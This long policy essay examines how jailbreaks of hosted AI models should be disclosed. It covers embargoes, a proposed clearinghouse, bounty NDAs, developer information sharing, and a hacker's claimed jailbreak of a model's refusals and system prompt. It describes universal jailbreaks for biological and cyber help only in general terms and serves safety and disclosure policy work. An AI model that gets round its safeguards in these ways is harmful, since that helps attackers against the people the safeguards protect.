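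After grading a report, the clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that left reasonable time for a fix. It would also help the developers share their fixes, for instance by hosting data on which they could all train classifiers. Each company would know that its competitors and its government had the same report, so it would have less to gain by ignoring it.

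When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the submitter publish, with credit, and pay a bounty from a fund the developers contributed to. It would also publish statistics for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how severe the jailbreaks were and how long fixes took.

Publication would stop at the third of the five levels of detail, the general class of technique. The prompt and the harmful output would stay confidential even after a fix. This answers much of the worry that publication gives attackers a usable attack, but ordinary readers could not reproduce the result and would have to trust the clearinghouse's account of it.

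The proposal does not specify how long the embargo should last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to the "few months" that were once normal in software, but Project Zero and Anthropic are both moving to 30 days for serious flaws. The limit for jailbreaks could be even shorter if developers really can change a classifier in days. The clearinghouse's operator would have to set a limit, because otherwise developers could argue about what was reasonable in every case.

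### How the idea developed

Anthropic argued early on for a similar arrangement between companies. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* takes software disclosure as its model and calls for a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and the measures that reduce them.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a larger role for outside finders. They used the word "flaw" because many failures of AI models are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. For example, a model may treat one group of people unfairly without anyone attacking it. They proposed fuller model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its uses, to give finders a standard against which to show a failure. The scope of a disclosure programme would grow as people discovered new kinds of flaw. An automated process would help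 to verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Such a panel could decide how often an unreliable jailbreak must work to count as a flaw.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors, proposes documents and institutions to put this approach into practice. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its reasoning that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* offers researchers a standard report form and a checklist of rules for good-faith testing. It offers developers legal wording to protect such testing, as well as designs for bounties that cover all kinds of flaws. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route each report to everyone affected.

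Some independent evaluators have since adopted their own disclosure rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives developers advance notice of ordinary security flaws and of the few most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. The policy counts a weakness as a security vulnerability only if malicious actors could get real help from it in the near term and a specific, feasible fix exists. Most other problems with a model's behaviour go into a separate category. The feasible-fix requirement matters for embargoes because a delay meant to allow a repair has little purpose when no repair is possible.

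### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, went on to build a working tool for sending reports. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only 3 let reporters stay anonymous, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, and the longest, from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Most forms also did not ask for details that developers need to fix a problem. For example, many asked only for the model's name, although a model may behave differently on a website than through a programming interface.

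A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For a newly found jailbreak, the answer would usually be yes only to the second, and the form would then ask about malicious use. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. After the reporter selects the affected products, the tool shows the usage policies the flaw may violate and suggests recipients for the report.

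FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. If the reporter only downloads it, nothing remains on a server. Otherwise, the reporter chooses recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinators, and the tool sends the report to each one through an automated connection or an official email address. One submission can reach three AI developers and CERT/CC without four separate forms. Each recipient assesses the report under its own rules.

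Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They had trouble with ambiguous terms, questions that lacked an "unknown" option and a lack of space to explain uploaded files, so the team changed the form. The sessions helped make the form easier to use, but did not measure whether people reported more flaws or developers fixed them sooner. The team leaves those questions to future work.

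The researchers released FLARE-AI in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it feeds reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, but that it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. FLARE-AI sets no embargo and publishes nothing itself. If a finder sends a jailbreak to CERT/CC, the 45-day rule could in principle supply a deadline, although CERT/CC may decline to publish. A developer that receives the same report directly has not agreed to any deadline.

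### Coordinating several developers

Suppose one jailbreak works on models from three companies. One company blocks it in two days, another needs three weeks, and the third never replies. The finder has to decide whether the fastest company may announce its fix and whether the silent one can delay publication for everyone. Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation, which leaves finders to manage these conflicts alone.

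CERT/CC published a formal model of such cases in 2022, a protocol called Vultron. It separates three processes that people often run together. Each participant handles the report at its own pace: it receives the report, judges it valid or invalid, accepts or defers the work, and eventually closes it. The participants share one embargo, which somebody proposes and the others accept or try to revise, and which later ends. The protocol also tracks the state of the flaw itself, which consists of six facts:

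- whether the vendor knows about it;
- whether a fix is ready;
- whether users have the fix;
- whether the public knows;
- whether a working exploit is public;
- whether anyone has seen attacks.

Any of the last three facts can be a reason to end the embargo early. In the example, the fast company could close its case after two days while the shared embargo stayed in force for the company that needed three weeks. The embargo would end on the agreed date even if the silent company had not replied.

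Embargoes are in some ways easier to manage for hosted AI models than for conventional software. When one company changes a classifier to fix a weakness, attackers get no patch to study, so an early fix endangers the users of slower companies less than a software patch would. Companies can also deploy a fix almost as soon as it is ready.

Partial repairs fit poorly into the Vultron model, in which a fix is either ready or not. Participants would need to agree in advance how low an attack's success rate must fall before they treat the weakness as closed. Otherwise each developer could decide for itself that its fix was ready.

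### A live channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic already runs one channel close to what supporters want. When it restored Fable 5 after the suspension in June 2026, it announced a HackerOne programme for researchers who find cyber jailbreaks in that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as markedly more open than usual. The table compares them with those of the company's CBRN bounty and the proposed clearinghouse.

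| | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Users and researchers who pass an identity check |
| NDA | None | Covers all findings | Covers full prompts and harmful outputs |
| Telling other developers | Allowed | Legally unclear | The clearinghouse notifies them |
| Publication | After the finder coordinates the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's express consent | When the embargo ends, in general terms |
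| Payment | None | Bounty | Bounty from a shared fund |

The programme shows that a leading developer can accept jailbreak reports from strangers without requiring them to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of government pressure over cyber risks, and they want the same terms for CBRN. Neither they nor Anthropic has reported how many people have used the programme or how quickly the company has acted on their reports.

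The terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, set no date on which a finder may publish even without agreement. The finder's freedom therefore depends on what happens if the two sides can't agree on timing. A request to coordinate can become a requirement for consent, as it does in Anthropic's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws, which excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic writes there that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation. A finder under those terms could not follow Project Zero's practice of announcing that a report exists.

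If the cyber jailbreak programme works the same way, it has coordination but no fixed deadline. The lack of a deadline may matter little while Anthropic is keen to show that it handles reports well, but it would matter more if a jailbreak proved embarrassing or hard to fix. Anthropic could remove the doubt with one sentence allowing researchers to publish a general description of a jailbreak after a stated number of days.

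### Safe harbour as a precondition

Jailbreak testing breaches developers' usage policies, so a company could respond to a report by closing the finder's account or threatening to sue. A researcher who depends on the account for other work has a good reason to say nothing, even if the company's disclosure process is well designed. For this reason, the 2025 paper by Longpre and his co-authors included legal wording for developers to adopt.

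In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a common safe harbour for good-faith AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It adds to a 2022 safe harbour for traditional software, which many companies have adopted. Companies can use the new one to set out which testing they authorise and how they will protect the people who do it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that "AI testing breaks down when expectations are unclear". With a shared text, researchers don't have to interpret a different promise from every company.

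The protection binds only the company that gives it, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on four developers' models needs a promise from all four. The protection also depends on its wording. Under its security bounty, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith, and reports must be unconditional and free of threats. A researcher who sets a publication date might worry that Anthropic would read it as a threat. But in its older disclosure policy, Anthropic asks for any plans to publish, which suggests that merely stating a date is acceptable.

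No company can promise that a finder won't be prosecuted. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing or sending child sexual abuse material may be a crime even when the purpose is to report it. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept such reports and directs people to the proper authorities. Nobody has built an equivalent route for a finder whose evidence includes, for example, a workable weapon design.

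### The risk of storing dangerous prompts in one place

An obvious objection to a clearinghouse is that a thief, a spy or a dishonest employee could take the most dangerous unfixed jailbreaks for many companies' models at once. Longpre and colleagues accept that collecting flaws centrally creates a target, so FLARE-AI keeps no central store and passes reports only to the recipients the reporter chooses.

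This answer works for a tool that forwards reports, but a full clearinghouse has to hold more. It can't grade a jailbreak it has never seen, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training classifiers. It could still limit what it kept by deleting harmful outputs once specialists had checked them and storing each prompt only until every affected developer had confirmed a fix. Its public statistics would need only dates, severity and model names. Training data is harder to protect, because developers would want to keep it and add to it.

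Developers already hold the prompts that people send them, and the bounty platforms that carry the reports may hold them too. Forwarding a report to ten recipients avoids a central store but creates ten copies, any of which could leak. A clearinghouse with strict controls might be safer if it sent each developer only what concerned that developer's models.

Governments and companies have accepted a similar risk for software. CERT/CC has long held reports of unpatched flaws, and the White House has now set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and discloses flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon. Participation is voluntary, and the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run the clearinghouse. If it ever accepted jailbreaks,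 some researchers might be reluctant to send it a working cyber jailbreak because the military could use it for its own purposes.

In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations published plans for an exchange called SAFE, in which companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. Under the draft, SAFE would be governed independently and no single vendor could control its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SAFE mainly concerns AI agents that exceed their authorised limits. A jailbreak clearinghouse would need the same independence, because it would publish how long each developer took to fix its models while relying on those developers for funding.

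## The case for keeping the details confidential

People who learn of a flaw in their software can install the patch, turn off the affected feature or disconnect the device. They need to know about the flaw because their machines stay at risk until they act. Users of a hosted AI model have nothing to install, because the developer changes a classifier on its own computers and the change applies to every user's next request.

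The person typing a jailbreak is usually in no danger. The potential victims are strangers, such as the owners of a network the user wants to break into, and reading the prompt wouldn't help them protect themselves. A working prompt is most useful to people who want the help it unlocks. Supporters of confidentiality therefore want finders to report jailbreaks to the developer in private, with no promise that anyone will publish the details later.

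A company that has built a product on a hosted model may need to respond to a jailbreak, for example by adding its own filters or searching its records for misuse. But the developer can warn such customers directly, and they rarely need the prompt itself. The argument for confidentiality is much weaker for open-weight models, because the people who run copies have to fix the weakness themselves.

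### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Secrecy protects the public if attackers would gain more from publication than defenders would. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge this for AI research. They were writing about scientific papers, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, so their framework needs some adapting to fit jailbreaks.

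Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication doesn't help attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers, nor those who can't understand or use it. The attackers who gain are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use a result but not to have produced it.

Defenders, too, gain only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. But they have more to do than attackers, because knowing about a danger doesn't remove it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. Finally, they compare what attackers and defenders gain.

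Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A programmer can usually write a patch that removes the flaw, and distributing it to millions of machines costs little. Attackers also search for flaws themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection.

Shevlane and Dafoe complained that people discussing AI had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held. For example, someone might use a technique for imitating voices to defraud people over the phone, and no patch can make the public harder to fool. They argued that the balance differs between fields, and that AI researchers should study several neighbouring fields before settling on their own rules. They did not conclude that AI research should be secret.

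Their questions give these answers for a typical software flaw and a typical jailbreak:

| Question | Flaw in installed software | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers use the published details? | Often only after more engineering | Often at once, if the details include the prompt |
| Would those who must act know without publication? | Many users would not | The developer knows from the report |
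| Would publication bring more people to the repair? | Often, especially for open-source software | Few, since only the developer can change its safeguards |
| Does an effective fix exist? | Usually | Often only a partial one |
| Who has to apply the fix? | Every user | The developer |

Shevlane and Dafoe count it in favour of publication when a fix is easy to distribute. A fix to a hosted model is easier to distribute than any software patch, but publication doesn't help to distribute it. This is the best reason to think that the software rule doesn't apply to AI models. Publication might still attract researchers who could invent better defences, although many of them could work from a general description or test the model under contract.

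The answers in the table also depend on the developer acting on a private report. If the developer ignores it, as xAI appears to have done with Barton-Cooper's report, secrecy leaves the weakness open to whoever finds it next.

### A cyber jailbreak and a biological one

The case for secrecy is stronger for some jailbreaks than for others. For example, it can differ between two universal jailbreaks of the same model if one gets help with breaking into computer networks and the other with biological weapons.

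Plenty of people would use the cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. An attacker can try the model's advice on a target, see within minutes whether it worked and ask again, so a published prompt would be useful immediately. But defenders also get many chances to respond. They can notice an intruder, patch the flaw that let the intruder in and restore lost data from a backup. Some attacks do lasting harm, for instance when they shut down a hospital's systems, but victims can recover from most of them.

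Developers are fairly open about cyber safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has published a detailed list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum is more careful and has experts review all its cyber publications before release because of the security risks, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. Both practices leave room for publishing general descriptions.

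A single successful use of the biological jailbreak could start an outbreak that nobody could reverse. The developer might block the prompt within a day, but anyone who had already copied the answer could still use it. Vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop than a classifier, and people could die in the meantime. Publishing the biological prompt by mistake would therefore do much more harm than publishing the cyber one by mistake, even if far fewer people misused it.

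The case for confidentiality also depends on the size of the Goldilocks zone, meaning how many attackers could use a published jailbreak but not find one themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, to get help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. A group that has to teach its members to jailbreak could plausibly fall in this zone. To make chemical or biological weapons, it would still need laboratory skills and materials that a prompt can't supply.

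The evidence about trained scientists is harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September 2026 that over eight months it had banned several accounts that used Claude for research on highly contagious diseases. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* describes one user who wanted help with a grant application to repeatedly mutate a mosquito-borne virus. In each of the five cases it cited, Anthropic suspected that the researchers had government or military ties in a country it had banned, were hiding their identity and location, or both. It found no concrete instance of malicious intent and accepted that the work might have been legitimate, such as vaccine research.

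The bans therefore show that a developer can struggle to tell a dangerous biologist from an ordinary one, but not that anyone would build a weapon with a published jailbreak. If monitoring can't reliably identify misuse, the developer depends more on its classifiers, and publishing a prompt that gets past them is more dangerous.

These differences may explain why Anthropic's terms are stricter for biology than for cyber. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure instead, and both explanations could be partly right. The severity of a biological attack justifies keeping prompts and answers from the public, but it doesn't justify letting finders warn other developers about cyber jailbreaks while leaving them unsure whether they may do the same for biology, where a missed warning could do more harm.

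### The terms of the biology bounties

Confidentiality is easy to justify when testing safeguards before release, because the public isn't yet relying on them and the developer can still change them. In 2024 Anthropic, which already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, added a test of unreleased safeguards. It offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as CBRN and cyber, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The next year Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 in a test of unreleased classifiers that concentrated on CBRN.

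The current programme mainly tests safeguards already in use. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers can apply at any time. Accepted researchers get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with the live classifiers. They try to find one technique that draws detailed answers across the set. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which it judges by an internal rubric and at its sole discretion.

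Participants sign an NDA. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal anything else, including the questions, details of the classifiers and "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)". Anthropic itself may store, share or publish the data they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

OpenAI ran a series of contests before it set up a lasting programme. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. A team that needed several prompts to answer all ten could win $10,000. OpenAI (2025) offered the same rewards for GPT-5 that September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and covered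 the model only in Codex Desktop, one of the company's applications. The terms of all three contests contain the same sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." (Completions are the model's answers.)

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward. The public terms of the two current programmes compare as follows:

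| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application at any time | Application at any time |
| Target | Universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers and reveal detailed biological information | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a preset biosafety challenge on GPT-5.6 and later models |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| NDA | Yes | Yes |
| What a finder may publish after a fix | Nothing about the jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent | No exception stated |

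The money partly compensates finders for giving up public credit. OpenAI's $50,000 reward is more than its usual $30,000 maximum for a critical security flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. Exceptional security flaws can earn a base reward of $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

A finder whose submission the company rejects gets neither money nor credit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Hacker News users complained that participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty who had signed the NDA had no recourse after a rejection. A company has less reason to keep a finding secret if it considers the finding too minor to pay for, so it could allow finders to describe rejected submissions, at least in general terms.

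### Sharing between developers

Developers can keep a jailbreak from the public and still tell one another about it. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that they may exchange:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks;
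- threats, such as details of people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients in its information-sharing pilot may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For instance, a company could test its own model with a rival's jailbreak, or generate training data from it to close a known gap. These limits make it safer for a company to tell a competitor about its own weaknesses. The Forum had six members when it described the pilot in May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

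The Forum also defends confidentiality on the grounds that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits or losing out to competitors. It warns against arrangements in which sharing something voluntarily creates a legal duty to report it. By the same reasoning, a rule that every shared jailbreak must eventually become public might lead companies to share fewer of them. The concern is plausible, though it also suits the Forum's members, because publication would embarrass them.

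By February 2026, members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cyber prompts that can serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May it called the first year's results promising and said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

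Readers of the two documents learn that a channel exists and that the Forum is pleased with it, but not how many jailbreaks the companies shared, how many of those worked on more than one company's model, or how quickly anyone fixed them. Publishing a count of jailbreaks and a typical time to fix them would reveal no company's secrets and help no attacker, so the arguments for confidentiality don't apply to these figures.

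The channel also does not include every frontier developer. SpaceXAI was not among the six companies, so a warning about a jailbreak that also worked on its Grok models would not have reached it under the agreement. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it still described that expansion as future work.

Private warnings can also accompany publication. Before the agreement, Anthropic had published several jailbreak weaknesses, and the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. Anthropic evidently thought those findings were safe to publish.

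### Objections to the NDAs

The NDAs cover jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed. Defenders of confidentiality can argue that a fix may be partial or temporary, and that the prompt may still work on another company's model. These are good reasons to keep the prompt secret for a long time, but weaker reasons to stop a finder from saying that a universal jailbreak existed in March and that the company blocked it in April.

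A second objection is that the finder may not be free to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, though Anthropic's ban on disclosing jailbreaks "outside of the Program" seems to cover such warnings. A company could answer that it will pass the warning on through the Forum, and that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. But the Forum's agreement is voluntary, and the finder can't check whether the company used it. This restriction is the hardest part of the NDAs to defend, because a warning sent to another developer's safety team helps attackers only if it leaks, so the main argument for secrecy hardly applies.

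Critics also say that NDAs protect companies' reputations. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Even if reputation is the motive, defenders can argue that the public benefits. A company that expected every successful jailbreak to become a headline might accept fewer outside testers or close its bounty, and it would then learn of fewer weaknesses.

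That reply would be more convincing if companies were equally quiet about their successes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to boast when a model withstands outside testing. If the developer publicises the attacks that failed and the NDA covers those that succeeded, customers and policymakers will think the safeguards are stronger than they are, and the finders won't be allowed to correct them.

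### Publishing the record without the prompt

One compromise is to keep the prompt and the harmful answers confidential permanently but disclose that the weakness existed, how severe it was and how long the developer took to fix it. The record for an imaginary jailbreak might read: universal biology jailbreak, highest severity, reported 3 March, blocked 9 March, successful in 1 of 200 attempts when retested. An attacker could do almost nothing with this, but a customer choosing between two models, or an official deciding whether to trust a company's promises, could learn a lot from a few dozen such records.

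The retest figure is included because the time to fix is easy to manipulate. A developer could block the exact wording of a prompt within an hour and report the weakness as fixed, even though slightly reworded versions would still work. If the record had to show how often the original prompt and close variants succeeded after the fix, a hasty repair would be visible.

Deciding when to publish the record is harder. An attacker learns little from news of another jailbreak in a typical model. But if a model has resisted every known attack, news that somebody has broken its biology safeguards could encourage others to try. This is a reason to wait until the developer has fixed the weakness. The rule would also need a publication deadline in case no fix came. If a biology jailbreak was still unfixed by then, the record could include only its existence and the date it was reported.

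Under this arrangement, researchers could not reproduce the attack, check the severity rating or use the prompt to test a new defence. A trusted outside body could do some of this for them, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it helped two companies replicate the boundary-point attack. Established researchers could also get the prompt under contract, much as FAR.AI offers its unredacted results on request. Other researchers would have to trust whoever had checked.

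Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and let finders describe their work in general terms. For a cyber jailbreak, the extra detail is probably worth the risk, because defenders can use it and most victims can recover. For a biological jailbreak, a capable attacker might learn where to start from the class of technique alone, so the finder could leave it out until developers had tested their models against the whole class.

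Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt most of this without a new institution. Anthropic already lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they took part in it. It could also let them disclose that a jailbreak exists, how severe it is, and when it was reported and fixed. OpenAI could put the same exceptions in its NDA. Neither company would have to release a prompt, and someone who found a jailbreak could take the bounty and still tell the public that the safeguards had failed.

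## The case against any embargo

People who want jailbreaks published after a delay and people who want them kept secret agree that the finder should tell the developer first and wait. Two other groups see little point in waiting. Supporters of full disclosure would publish at once, because they think secrecy protects attackers and slow vendors more than it protects the public. Several AI developers doubt that disclosure programmes can handle flaws like jailbreaks, so they see nothing to embargo.

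### The argument for full disclosure

The security writer Bruce Schneier made one of the best-known cases for publishing flaws in full. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) describes the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw, rises when someone finds it and again as word spreads, and rises most when someone writes an exploit that unskilled people can run. A patch reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, because many people don't install it. Schneier calls the area under this curve the window of exposure, which both sides of the argument want to shrink. An embargo keeps the danger low by limiting who knows about the flaw, whereas publication raises the danger but may end it sooner.

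Schneier argues that secrecy reduces the danger less than people think. The researcher who reports a flaw is not always the first to find it, and attackers have sometimes shared a flaw for months or years before the vendor heard of it. Secrecy also leaves customers to choose products without knowing about the problem. In 2001 Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and said the system was still secure. Without the details, a company considering the system had to trust either Ferguson or Intel.

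Much of the argument concerns vendors' motives. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier says that software flaws harm customers much more than the company, so the company treats them as a publicity problem and researchers have to make the publicity worse to get a repair. He says companies at first ignored private reports, then denied that the flaws were real when researchers announced them without details. They started fixing flaws only after researchers published the full details.

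Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing the details of flaws "information anarchy". He listed Code Red, Nimda and three other malicious programs that attackers wrote after researchers had shown how the underlying flaws worked. Schneier accepted that published details help attackers, but thought faster repairs outweighed the harm. He based this on how the industry had changed over about eight years. He did not compare the number of attacks with and without publication, so his essays provide stronger support for the claim that publicity speeds up repairs than for the claim that it reduces harm overall.

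Schneier also set limits on disclosure. He would give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish as promised. He opposed distributing easy-to-use exploits. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if the flaws were hard to fix and could cause serious harm. A working prompt that gets help with biological weapons is easy to use and could cause serious harm, so by his rules he would probably not post it.

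By 2007 he was calling it a good idea to give vendors a head start, but only as long as full disclosure remained the threat. In 2006, Shostack + Friends Blog's *“Faux” Disclosure* had replied to an earlier post of his with a related point, that vendors act because they fear what publication would do to their customers. The threat of publication can work even if the researcher doesn't publish on the first day, so these arguments support an embargo with a fixed deadline at least as well as they support no embargo.

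### The argument from AI tools

Open-source maintainers raised a more thorough objection to embargoes in April 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on the oss-security mailing list, Stanley asked whether maintainers should assume that others can easily find any flaw that a researcher found with a language model. Bachmeyer (2026) answered that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public, because a model that can find a bug for a well-meaning researcher can find the same bug for an attacker who asks a similar question.

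Tarreau (2026), who had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, wrote that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He thought a determined attacker wouldn't need the most powerful model and could get the same result more slowly by running a small one several times. Allard (2026) went further and said embargoes had always been a very poor idea. In May, Coopersmith (2026) linked to statements from maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's naming system. These maintainers faced similar floods of reports and seemed to agree with Stanley's suggestion.

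Others in the thread thought this went too far. Dahlman (2026) argued that a bug someone finds by running a small model on a desktop computer is likely to be found again soon, but one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing is not. He also pointed out that AI tools had sped up finding flaws more than writing secure fixes. He argued that dropping an embargo doesn't produce a fix and that constant emergencies would slow maintainers down.

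Immediate publication can also discourage people from reporting. A participant posting as ROI AI (2026) had sent a dozen reports to OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, where Stanley helps to manage reports. When OpenStack made one serious report public, ROI AI objected and said they would not have sent it had they known. ROI AI also thought people were exaggerating how often duplicates occur, and said Stanley had not called any of the dozen reports a duplicate. Those reports are the closest any of these participants came to measuring rediscovery, but ROI AI has a stake in the answer.

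### From software bugs to jailbreaks

The thread is about software, and some of its arguments apply to jailbreaks better than others. Bachmeyer's argument applies to jailbreaks that combine familiar tricks, since anyone can try the same combinations and automate the search. Dahlman's reply applies too. A prompt that costs a few hundred dollars to find deserves less protection than one that took a specialist weeks, and a developer could ask finders how much time and money they had spent. How often different people find the same jailbreak would have to be measured.

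Tarreau's objection is much weaker for hosted models. Open-source maintainers under an embargo may have to hold back a finished fix until the agreed date, because its code would reveal the flaw, and users are exposed during that wait. The developer of a hosted model can deploy a new classifier without giving attackers its code to study, so an embargo on the details does not have to delay the repair.

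Even Tarreau removes unnecessary details from the notes that accompany his code changes before he releases a fix. An AI developer that blocked a jailbreak quickly and said little about it would be doing much the same. His practice therefore supports fast repair, but not posting a working prompt before the developer has seen it.

Stanley's hope that a wider community would help with repairs applies only to open-weight models, for which volunteers could build and share filters. The case for early publication is strongest for these models, although a general description of the attack would often be enough for volunteers to start work.

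### Pliny's claims about Fable 5

An immediate post may settle little, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour.

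Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems but had got the model to continue despite its own refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the most serious risks run separately, so getting past a refusal does not disable them. Anthropic examined the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

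The screenshots are reasonable evidence that somebody got answers that a model apparently should have refused to give. They can't show which model wrote an answer, whether a classifier checked the exchange, how often the method works, or whether the answer would help anyone cause harm. Fable 5 hands requests in sensitive areas to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so either could have written the answer. A chemist could judge a chemistry answer from a screenshot but couldn't tell whether the safeguards had failed.

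Outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial either. Only the company could search its usage records, and it was judging its own newly launched product. It also defined a jailbreak strictly, as something that bypasses the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with high-risk activities. Under that definition, Pliny could have defeated the refusal training without jailbreaking Fable 5.

Schneier (2026), in the short post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, repeated as fact the claim that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. He did not name the person or mention Anthropic's denial, though several readers assumed he meant Pliny. One of them, Matthias Urlichs, doubted that the episode meant much, since the vast majority of users lack Pliny's tools and experience. But users would not need those tools or that experience if someone posted a prompt they could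 copy.

Schneier wrote in 2001 that a vendor can deny a flaw if the researcher publishes only vague statements. His remedy was to publish working code, which also lets others check the patch. But publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons would release the material that the safeguards exist to withhold. An independent tester with the prompt and access to the model could establish whether the jailbreak works without publishing the prompt or the answer.

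Pliny's posting did get a quick response. Anthropic looked at the examples and searched its records in the week of the launch, while xAI answered Barton-Cooper's private report with only an automated reply. Because the companies differ, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from publicity. Anthropic's public response was also a denial, so even if publicity makes a company answer, the company may still decide that it has nothing to repair.

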